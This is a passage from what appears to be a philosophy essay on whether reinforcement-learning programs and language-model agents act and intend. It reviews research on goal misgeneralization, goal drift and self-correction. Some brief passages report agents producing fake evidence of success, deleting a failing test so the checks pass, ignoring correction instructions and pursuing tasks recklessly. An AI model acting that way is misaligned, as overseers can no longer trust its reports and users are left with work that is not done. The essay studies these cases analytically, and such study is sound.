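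But part of the dispute is substantive. If only experience can give a state a definite content, the duplicate has neither a plan nor a pseudo-plan to bake bread, because there is no fact about what its state is a plan to do. If function can give a state content, the duplicate has a state that represents bread as something to be made, guides its behaviour for hours and gives way when other things matter more. That is what Bratman and Shepherd require of an intention. The duplicate would still lack pleasure and the experience of acting, but it would be hard to deny that it intended to bake. This second view seems more plausible, because the kind of indeterminacy in Quine's example doesn't affect whether a plan succeeds. One can accept this view without agreeing with Dennett that successful prediction is enough for having beliefs.

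Even so, the verdict applies only to a being with a person's full functional organisation, including memory and the ability to revise plans. It gives no reason to think that something with much less of that organisation intends anything.

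## Game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning

Programs that learn to play games exist, unlike the zombie, but they have only a small part of a person's functional organisation, which the zombie has in full. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, and researchers in that field routinely call them agents.

### A mouse in a maze

Suppose a program moves a mouse through a small maze. From the starting square, the mouse can go left to a crumb or right into an empty passage, which leads to a piece of cheese. The run ends when the mouse eats the crumb or the cheese.

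A reward is a number that the program receives after a move, here 1 for the crumb, 10 for the cheese and 0 otherwise. A policy is the learned rule that maps the program's situation to its next move. A value estimate is the program's current prediction of how much reward will follow a given move, with later rewards counting for less.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how a common method called Q-learning improves these estimates. After each move, the program calculates

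*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

*R* is the reward the program has just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its estimate for the move it has just made, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best move from the new square. *γ* is the discount on later rewards. The program then changes its old estimate by a fraction of the result. With *γ* at 0.9, the fraction at a half and every estimate starting at zero, three runs to the cheese change the estimates as follows.

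| Run | Estimate for entering the passage | Estimate for going on to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

Entering the passage gives no immediate reward, so its estimate stays at zero on the first run. On the second run it rises because the next square now has a high estimate. The estimate for going left cannot exceed 1, so after two runs a program that picks the move with the highest estimate will go right.

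This program is model-free, meaning it stores no record of where its moves lead. A model-based program stores such a record and can use it for forward search. It calculates that going left gives 1 and that going right and then onward gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it goes right. If somebody swaps the cheese and the crumb, the model-based program goes left as soon as its record has the new positions, while the model-free program needs more runs to correct its old estimates.

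### Training and play

The program has two feedback loops, one in training and one in play. In training, rewards change the program's estimates and therefore its policy. The estimate for going on to the cheese starts 10 too low, and is then 5, 2.5 and 1.25 too low. The error halves with each correction, as a torpedo's can. Engineers often stop training once the program plays well enough. In play, the fixed policy responds to each new situation. If someone lifts the mouse out of the passage and puts it back at the start, it goes right again.

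Guidance, in Frankfurt's sense, concerns a movement while it is under way, so it seems to occur during play rather than training. Training improves later runs but doesn't correct the current one. Similarly, driving lessons explain why a woman steers well, but she does the steering. The distinction is less sharp for a program that keeps learning during a run, because a bad result may change what it does a moment later.

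But if guidance occurs entirely during play, it doesn't matter where the policy came from. A programmer could have written "at the start, go right; in the passage, go on" in a minute, and the mouse would recover from being moved just as well as it does with a learned policy.

### Butlin's minimal agents

Butlin thinks that where the policy came from does matter. He first argues that Dretske's condition is too easy to meet. The condition is that learning must have given a system's internal states control over its behaviour. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training led this pattern to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's condition, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

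AlexNet learned by supervised learning. After each picture it received the correct label, and its own label had no effect on which picture came next. The mouse program receives only a reward, never the correct move, and each move affects which square it faces next. To do well, it has to learn to choose moves based on where they lead. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and defines agency in terms of it. On his view, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. A process that includes learning must lead it to respond selectively to its inputs, and this process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

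On Butlin's account, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. A man who spends an evening learning the same thing is surely acting, but Butlin can reply that he learned to reach and pull in other situations, where his movements did change what he faced next.

A program that mimics the trained one is a harder case. Suppose engineers record the trained program's move from every square in the maze, then use supervised learning to teach a second program those moves. Both programs now make the same move from every square. Butlin says that the original is still an agent after its training ends, but that the mimic is not an agent. The original learned from the effects of its moves on later rewards, whereas those effects influenced the mimic only through its training data.

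This difference in how the two policies came about is real, but it seems too slight to decide which of them acts. The mimic also goes right because going right leads to cheese, though the causal route is somewhat longer. Butlin accepts a similar result for people. He thinks a perfect replica of an adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent, although it could walk out and ask for a towel. It is more natural to say that the replica acts and that its past doesn't explain why.

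Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, requires learning for a different reason. Räz thinks that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and that it comes to own the mechanism by learning. In one of Räz's examples, a program defends a line against an attacker that shows an arrow before each move. The designers don't tell the program what the arrows mean. It learns which way to go from rewards for blocking attacks, and control gradually passes from the designers to the program as it learns.

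Räz has a good answer to the suggestion that the program's goals are simply its designers', but showing that a mechanism isn't the designers' own doesn't show that it is the agent's own. A woman's immune system learns from one infection to fight the next one better, and nobody designed the result, yet fighting off a cold is not something she does. Butlin attributes goals to the whole system because the whole system is what interacts with its surroundings over an episode. This helps with the immune system only if we can already distinguish the woman's interactions from those of her parts.

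### Acting for reasons

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) goes further and argues that systems that search ahead with a model are capable of what may reasonably be called action for reasons. The maze example shows why this is plausible. The model-free program has a high number for "right" but doesn't represent that the cheese is in that direction. The model-based program represents where the move leads and how much reward is there, and these two representations together cause the move. They are fairly close to Davidson's pair of a belief and a pro attitude, although Davidson would have denied that either program has beliefs, since neither has language.

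In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) proposes a stricter view, on which the essential property of any agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. An essential property in this sense is "super-explanatory", which roughly means that it explains why members of the kind have so much else in common, as molecular structure does for water.

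The two proposals seem to disagree about the model-free mouse. Butlin counts it as a minimal agent. It has an estimate of the reward for going left even when it goes right, but it doesn't represent what it would find there. *Agency as a functional kind* requires an agent to have a model. If a model has to represent what would happen, this program has none and is not an agent, and presumably neither is Burge's paramecium. But the paper's definition is deliberately flexible, and someone could count the reward estimate as a very poor model. The proposal would then exclude much less, so its scope depends on what counts as a model.

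### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Researchers have little agreement on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they have used the term for predictors of what will happen next, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. The idea that successful control requires some kind of model is much older. Conant and Ashby tried to prove it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970).

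One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary, and the hunter's brain has to respond so that the shot hits anyway. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcomes, and the best regulators make it as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest of these regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Its responses are then a function of the system's states, and they call this being a model of the system. They concluded that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

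Conant and Ashby also call regulation by error, which the 1943 paper had made central, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it can't act until there is an error. A cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools, but this is only a backup. If cold air blows on the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its blood gets warmer without cooling first.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some of the best regulators are not models, but say that these are needlessly complex, like one that picks at random between two equally good responses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out a more serious problem in *General agents contain world models*, which is that a regulator could make the same response to every state and still qualify as a model. For example, if leaving the heater on full were the best way to keep a greenhouse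 at a steady temperature, a heater stuck on full would count as a model of the weather.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. Whenever a system succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. But the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the jammed heater, and the observer decides what the system is supposed to keep steady. Virgo and colleagues compare this to Dennett's intentional stance. We can therefore use their theorem to describe a regulator consistently as an agent, but not to determine which regulators are agents.

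Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about programs that can pursue many different goals. It applies to any program that can follow every instruction made up of at most *n* subgoals, with a chance of success never more than a fraction *δ* below the best possible. Anyone who knows what such a program would do when given each goal can calculate approximately how likely every action is to lead from any state to any other.

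Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. We offer the program a choice between two tasks, opening the door at most *r* times in ten pushes or opening it more than *r* times, and design the tasks so that its first move shows which one it is attempting. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A competent program therefore switches tasks when *r* goes from 6 to 7, and from this we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the program or asking it about the door.

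If the true probability is *P*, the error in our estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

When an event has an even chance, an estimate of its probability recovered from a perfect program that can handle 51 subgoals is off by at most 0.1. With 201 subgoals, this bound falls to 0.05. For a program that does only half as well as possible, the bound is 0.1 with 101 subgoals. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from a program that is only good at goals it must achieve with its next move.

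They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 possible actions. With more training, their programs could pursue longer goals, and the recovered model became more accurate. The model improved even though every program failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

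However, the theorem doesn't cover the model-free mouse, which has only one goal. It also doesn't show that a program uses the model. A railway clerk might memorise which of any two journeys is quicker. We could work out much of the timetable from enough of the clerk's answers, even if the clerk had never thought about a timetable. A program with a huge range of goals could hardly memorise a response to each, so it probably contains something more compact. But Richens and colleagues explicitly claim only that the policy encodes a model, while Davoody Beni's criterion requires an ability to make models. We would have to examine a program's internal workings to find out whether it plans with what it has learned.

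### Finding a plan in a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The program was given no model of the game and learned from 250 million moves. It performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

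Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the program's internal activity whether the program would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Their predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the program began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the program stand still for the first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes became steadily better predictions of what it did later.

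These routes might still have been only a by-product of the process that chose the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed 400 levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 the player had to walk to the boxes, and in the other 200 it had to push a box. The program normally took the short route. The researchers changed its internal activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the long route as the way to start. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size using untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of levels the program then solved by the long route.

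| Layer altered | Walking, trained probe | Walking, untrained probe | Pushing, trained probe | Pushing, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The difference is large in nearly every row, although the results for untrained probes varied a lot between probes. This is good evidence that the program contains something like Shepherd's plan-states, which specify what to do and help bring it about. The probes seem to detect plans rather than just forecasts of what the program will do, because changing the representations changed the route.

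The evidence is also more direct than the evidence about *Portia*. The spider's detours were consistent with several explanations of what it retained when the lure was out of sight, and researchers could not alter any route it had stored. However, Bush and colleagues studied one program in detail, and they leave open whether such programs can learn to plan in all kinds of environments.

### The coin or the end of the level?

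The Sokoban program's plans lead to the targets its designers cared about, but earlier experiments had shown that training doesn't guarantee this. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The programs still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

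More varied training largely prevented this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to get coins anywhere.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment and tested their trained program on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained program jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

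On Shepherd's definition, control is a success rate, so how much control such a program has depends on the goal. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often their program reached the end, so the figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose the program plays 100 levels of each kind, and a level continues after the character takes the coin.

| Goal we attribute | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere |
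|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 92 (0.92) | 59 (0.59) |
| Reach the end | 92 (0.92) | 90 (0.90) |

Both figures in the right-hand column describe the same 100 runs. Moving the coin considerably reduced the program's control if its goal is to get the coin, but hardly reduced it if its goal is to reach the end of the level.

Shepherd would say that control is relative to a plan-state the agent has. If nothing in the program represents the coin as something to reach, its success rate of 0.59 doesn't measure its control over anything, just as how often a commuter passes a bakery doesn't measure her control over passing bakeries. So we need to know the program's goal before we can measure its control. We can't identify that goal by choosing the one with the highest success rate, because "stay on the screen" would score 1.00.

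Langosco and colleagues treat behaviour as goal-directed if it is more probable given that the system is pursuing some reward than given that it is an unoptimised device. They then ask which reward would best explain it. The CoinRun program might have been heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right, and further tests favoured moving right. They also found that the part of the program that chooses moves and the part that estimates values had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it harder to say that the program has a single goal.

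Sometimes training does not settle what a program's goal is, even for its designers. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the researchers had wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and nothing in the training distinguished the two. Scheffler's example of a cat at a mousehole raised the same problem, because the cat would also have gone after cream.

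CoinRun is also awkward for Butlin's account of goals. Running right persisted in training because it led to the coin, which gave the reward. On his account the program's goal is greater reward, so it presumably fails by its own standard when it runs past the coin. Yet nothing in its play corrects the failure, and it doesn't turn back. Okasha's discussion of plankton suggests a better description, that the behaviour is *for* getting the coin but aims at the end of the level. We have to study play to discover that aim, because training explains only what the behaviour is for.

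### Feedback, selection and intention

The policies of these programs can pass the 1943 test for purpose, because their behaviour changes with their situation in ways that bring them closer to an end state, but they need not contain a reference signal of the kind Powers described. The model-free mouse, for example, has a best move for each square and never compares its position with the cheese. The Sokoban player comes closer to having a reference signal, because its plan specifies where each box should end up.

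On Wu's theory, the programs face selection problems at every move, and the Sokoban player's plan is a bias that resolves them. As with the sorting program, it remains open whether the grid of symbols the Sokoban player receives counts as a perception of its own.

The experiments on the Sokoban player also raise Frankfurt's question of whether the program's taking the long route was something it did, given that the experimenters had written that route into it. They changed its plan, but the program still had to find its way round the walls and finish the level, so they were not moving it as the boy moved the spider's legs. The program therefore seems to have guided its moves, though it did not originate the plan. A person acting on a hypnotist's suggestion might be in a similar position.

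Whether the program acts intentionally depends on how much an intention requires. It has a plan that guides several moves, and it drops that plan when it finds a better one. Shepherd requires little more than this, provided that the plan belongs to the agent. On Bratman's account, intentions also settle conflicts between a person's different projects, and the Sokoban program has only one project. It can't put off a level to do something else, or decide that the level isn't worth solving.

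None of this depends on whether reward feels like anything. In these programs a reward is a number used to adjust the policy, although the word suggests pleasure, and after training the program can play without receiving any. Smithies would deny that such a program desires to move the boxes, but Bush and colleagues could still read its plan and change it, and the program then moved the boxes differently.

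## Language-model agents carrying out long tasks

A language-model agent can be given different tasks in ordinary language, whereas the Sokoban program had only one kind of task, which its designers chose before training began. The agent is built around a language model, a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning. Software called a scaffold runs the model in a loop in which it issues commands, reads the results and continues working on the task.

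### One repair, step by step

Suppose a library's computer wrongly charges a late fee for books returned on the day they are due, and a librarian asks an agent to fix this. The scaffold passes the request to the model with a list of commands it can use. The model produces a command to search the program for the word "fee". The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. It finds a line that charges a fee when a book is zero or more days late, changes "zero or more" to "more than zero", and runs the program's 42 tests, which check its answers in known cases. One test fails because a separate routine for books returned by post has the same mistake. The model corrects that routine and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the model reports that it has finished.

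A model producing a single reply might have suggested the same first edit, but it would not have found out about the postal returns. The agent gets feedback because the test results become part of the model's next input. This is negative feedback in the 1943 sense, since the difference between one failed test and the goal of none controls what the agent does next. A single reply also contains a feedback loop, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, and a model can write a wrong sum and then correct it. But that loop adds no new information about the library's program.

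The librarian's request stays in the text, so the model works from it at every step. The network's connection strengths, called weights, normally don't change during a run. They give the model a general disposition to carry out requests, but the specific goal comes from the librarian's request. When the text gets too long, the scaffold may replace the older part with a summary. If the summary left out the postal returns, the agent could lose that part of its goal even though the weights hadn't changed.

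The tests provide another standard, and it can conflict with the request. If the agent deleted the failing test, no tests would fail, but some borrowers would still be paying the fee. The candle under the thermostat caused a similar error. To find out whether the agent's goal is to fix the fee or to pass the tests, we would have to see what it does when it can't do both.

### Task length as a measure of control

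*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The best-known measure from METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where they work, is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, not the time the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in this sense resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

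METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ),

where *H* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off. If *H* were 10 hours and *b* were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance at a task of two and a half hours and a 25% chance at one of 30 hours.

This resembles Shepherd's measure of control, except that METR combines many tasks that need different plans, whereas Shepherd holds the plan constant and varies the circumstances. An agent based on GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an overall success rate of one half describes few of the individual tasks. METR runs each task six times from the same starting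 point, so six successes wouldn't show that the agent could cope if a colleague had rewritten half the program overnight.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. When METR (2026) released an earlier set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take 8 hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would hardly change how fast they double. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

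The measure mostly leaves out work whose success nobody can check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for its real work and 41 times as long as Google's. None of this is a problem for Shepherd, who never expected one number to capture an agent's control. These agents have much control over well-specified software tasks and considerably less over messier work.

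### Unable, or not trying?

An agent may fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) counts only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. It estimates a model's abilities from subtasks, then checks whether the model uses them in a larger task. Suppose a model asked only to measure a block can do so accurately by averaging 20 readings. When told to build the tallest tower it can, it takes two readings per block and picks the wrong blocks. It could have measured them accurately, so it seems not to have fully pursued the goal.

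This is a sensible distinction, but combining subtasks is also an ability. A student who can add and can read a map may still be unable to plan a journey, and we wouldn't conclude from that that she doesn't want to make the journey.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a series of small grids to cross. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, a learned association was competing with the goal in the instructions, much as habit can compete with a person's intention.

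Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. Around 70% of the squares on these maps were correct. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. Some of this agreement must be chance, because there are only four moves and at least one is right on any map, so many of the mistakes would be right even on an unrelated map.

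They also found signs of planning. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, since an agent that has just moved right will often move right again. After the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting long sequences, perhaps because the model was by then mainly selecting its next move.

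The evidence is weaker than it was for the Sokoban player, whose route changed when researchers changed its plan. In preliminary tests on GPT-OSS-20B, altering the activity of one layer did not affect the model's moves. Only altering every layer together did. The probes detected information about where the model is going, but it isn't yet clear whether that information guides its moves.

### Holding on to the goal

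Guidance in Frankfurt's sense requires an agent to compensate for interference, and over a long run much of the interference comes from the text in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received news stories and emails that put pressure on them to pursue the other goal but contained no order to change. All four models drifted from their goal to some extent, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

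Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They score drift at any moment as

0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*,

where *A* is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that suit the other goal, and *T* is the total. An agent with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Over 30 simulated quarters, every newer model scored essentially zero.

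They then let an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drift for 30 quarters before a newer model took over with access to the whole record. The original instruction was still there, but several models kept drifting. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted drifting across the versions of the experiment.

In one version, the agent had to minimise emissions for a while and then return to maximising profit. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks. But they kept the low-emission stocks it had bought, although they had been instructed to use the entire budget. Their goal had changed, but it did not guide all of their behaviour.

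### Recovering from mistakes

Over a long task, noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and any mistake it doesn't correct ruins the task. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to a half after 69 steps. If it notices and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, the chance doesn't fall to a half until 693 steps.

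Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, and that telling them to check their work doesn't fully solve this. Removing older text helps only when the agent doesn't need it for the task. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models write out their reasoning before each answer.

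Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct an error because they can't recognise it. The same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui defines a model's "blind spot" as the proportional drop in its accuracy when the error is its own. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 models that don't write out reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3%.

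Frankfurt requires an agent to be prepared to intervene, not merely able to. These models were able to intervene but mostly not disposed to do so on their own output, though one word was often enough to change that. Tsui traces the problem to training examples that contain hardly any corrections. However, Tsui inserted most of the errors artificially. When the models were shown their own real mistakes as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may therefore be unable to recognise many real mistakes, whoever appears to have made them.

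A coding agent's tests can reveal errors it would otherwise have missed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) finds that 71% of successful runs by coding agents include recovery from at least one error. Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after success had become impossible, and in 26% the agent produced fake evidence that it had succeeded. *Wink* (2026) examines agents that received instructions to correct their course. When these agents did not recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the instructions (37% of cases).

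An agent can also pursue its task too single-mindedly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This could be strong goal pursuit or defective guidance, depending on what the goal was. If the goal was to finish the task, the models compensated well for obstacles. But if it was to finish the task within a simulation, their guidance was defective, because they kept going after evidence had appeared that should have stopped them.

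Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by making the evidence impossible to overlook. If the model then stops, it had probably been using its evidence badly, whereas if it registers the evidence and still carries on, its goal lacks the limit its developers intended. In either case, persistence alone is a poor measure of guidance, because guidance includes stopping when there is good reason to.

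### Whose control is it?

When the library agent corrects the fee, we might attribute the control to the network, this particular run of it, the helpful assistant it portrays, or the scaffold.

The network is an unlikely candidate because the same weights may be serving thousands of people at once on unrelated tasks, and nothing in them records that the postal returns still need attention. The scaffold carries out the commands and can end the run, but an ordinary scaffold has no plan for repairing the fee. It is like the muscles and nerves a person needs for reaching, which don't decide what she reaches for.

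The best candidate for the agent is the running instance, which is the network at work on this particular text, together with the scaffold connecting it to the library's computer. Only the instance has both a plan for this repair and the means of carrying it out. Menon and colleagues' experiment supports the view that both the text and the network shape what the agent does. Replacing the network halfway through often left the drift in place, so the text must account for much of the agent's behaviour. But GPT-5.1 usually returned to the original instruction when other models didn't, so the text's effect also depends on the network.

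Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of a language model as playing a character, such as an assistant. In their example, a model playing twenty questions is asked to think of an object, answer questions about it and finally reveal it. The model may name a pencil, but if you run the last step again from the same text, it may name a candle, provided that both fit its earlier answers. Unlike an honest human player, it never settled on an object. Someone could object that the repair agent likewise has no goal of its own and only produces what a helpful programmer would write next.

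But a performance can include real actions. If an actor playing a burglar picks a real lock on stage, she opens it intentionally, even though the burglar is fictional. Likewise, the library's program really changes, and the agent really responds when a test fails. Shanahan and his co-authors themselves warn that a model playing a dangerous character could do real harm if it can use tools such as email.

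The critic can answer that the actor opens the lock because she has her own goals, such as getting through the scene, and that nobody has shown there is an actor behind the assistant. This is fair, but it depends on the assumption that a goal must be separate from the role being played. A new doctor who begins by imitating how doctors talk may come to treat patients without any separate goal behind the imitation.

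Twenty questions is also an unusually favourable example for the objection, because nothing in the text determines what the object is. In the repair example, the text contains the request, the edits and the failure message, so a rerun of the last step would probably attempt the same correction. The objection is much stronger where there is no such record. If the model says it has always loved libraries, for example, we have little reason to think that anything in the instance corresponds to this claim.

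### Transformer attention and Wu's attention

Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention. The word has a different meaning here than in Wu's criterion, so a model doesn't automatically meet the criterion by using this operation. For each token, the network scores the tokens in the text so far and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens to score, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of e²/(e² + e⁰) and e⁰/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88 and 0.12. The network then mixes information from the two tokens in those proportions.

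On Wu's theory, a subject attends to something by selecting it to guide a response. Transformer attention instead mixes information from different tokens, so tokens with lower weights still contribute. A large model also computes attention in hundreds or thousands of places for every token it produces, and a high weight in one place may make no difference to the output. These weights belong at the subpersonal level, like the firing of neurons in a person's visual system.

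If the agent attends in Wu's sense, we should look for its attention in the run as a whole. The library's program might have 60 files, and the agent could open, edit or delete any of them. It opens the one about fees and edits a line, and the librarian's request explains why it chose this action over the others. The agent therefore faces a selection problem, and the request biases its selection. The transformer's operation may help to produce the selection, as competition between neurons does in people. As with the Sokoban player, it is unclear whether the text the model receives counts as its own perception, so the agent meets Wu's criterion in structure but perhaps not in full.

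### Beliefs, desires and reasons

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, with 25 characters run by a language model. The software stored each character's observations, plans and conclusions as English sentences and retrieved the relevant ones when the character had to act. One character, Isabella, started with the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, who passed the news on, and five of them turned up at the right time.

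Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the stored sentences function as beliefs and desires because they represent the world or a goal, combine with each other, and together cause behaviour that makes sense given what they represent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore think the agents have beliefs according to the leading theories, whether those theories define belief by inner representations, by dispositions or by what best explains behaviour.

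If somebody changed the date in a guest's stored plan from 14 to 15 February, the guest would come a day late. The plan therefore differs from a sentence in a diary, which might be offered as an example of stored text that isn't a belief, because the diary does nothing with its sentences. Smithies would still deny that the plan is a belief unless it had some connection to experience, and the argument would then be the same as the one about the zombie.

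An agent's statements also don't always match what it does. When an agent fails a task but reports success with fake evidence, we shouldn't conclude that it believes it succeeded. Its statements are good evidence of its beliefs only to the extent that changing them changes its behaviour, and someone has to check this in each case.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks that no single property makes something an agent. Dung proposes five dimensions on which systems can differ and defines all of them without mentioning experience. In the table below, the descriptions of a single reply largely follow Dung's remarks on language models, and the right-hand column applies the account to the library agent.

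| Dimension | A model giving a single reply | The library agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states despite disturbance | Has at most the goal of predicting text accurately | Keeps working after a test fails |
| Autonomy: functioning without intervention | Starts only when someone sends a prompt | Starts on request, then takes each step unprompted |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without someone else's help | Only produces text for a person to use | Changes the program itself |
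| Planning: making decisions that depend on one another | Limited to what the reply contains | Searches, edits and tests in a useful order |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons | Doubtful | Disputed |

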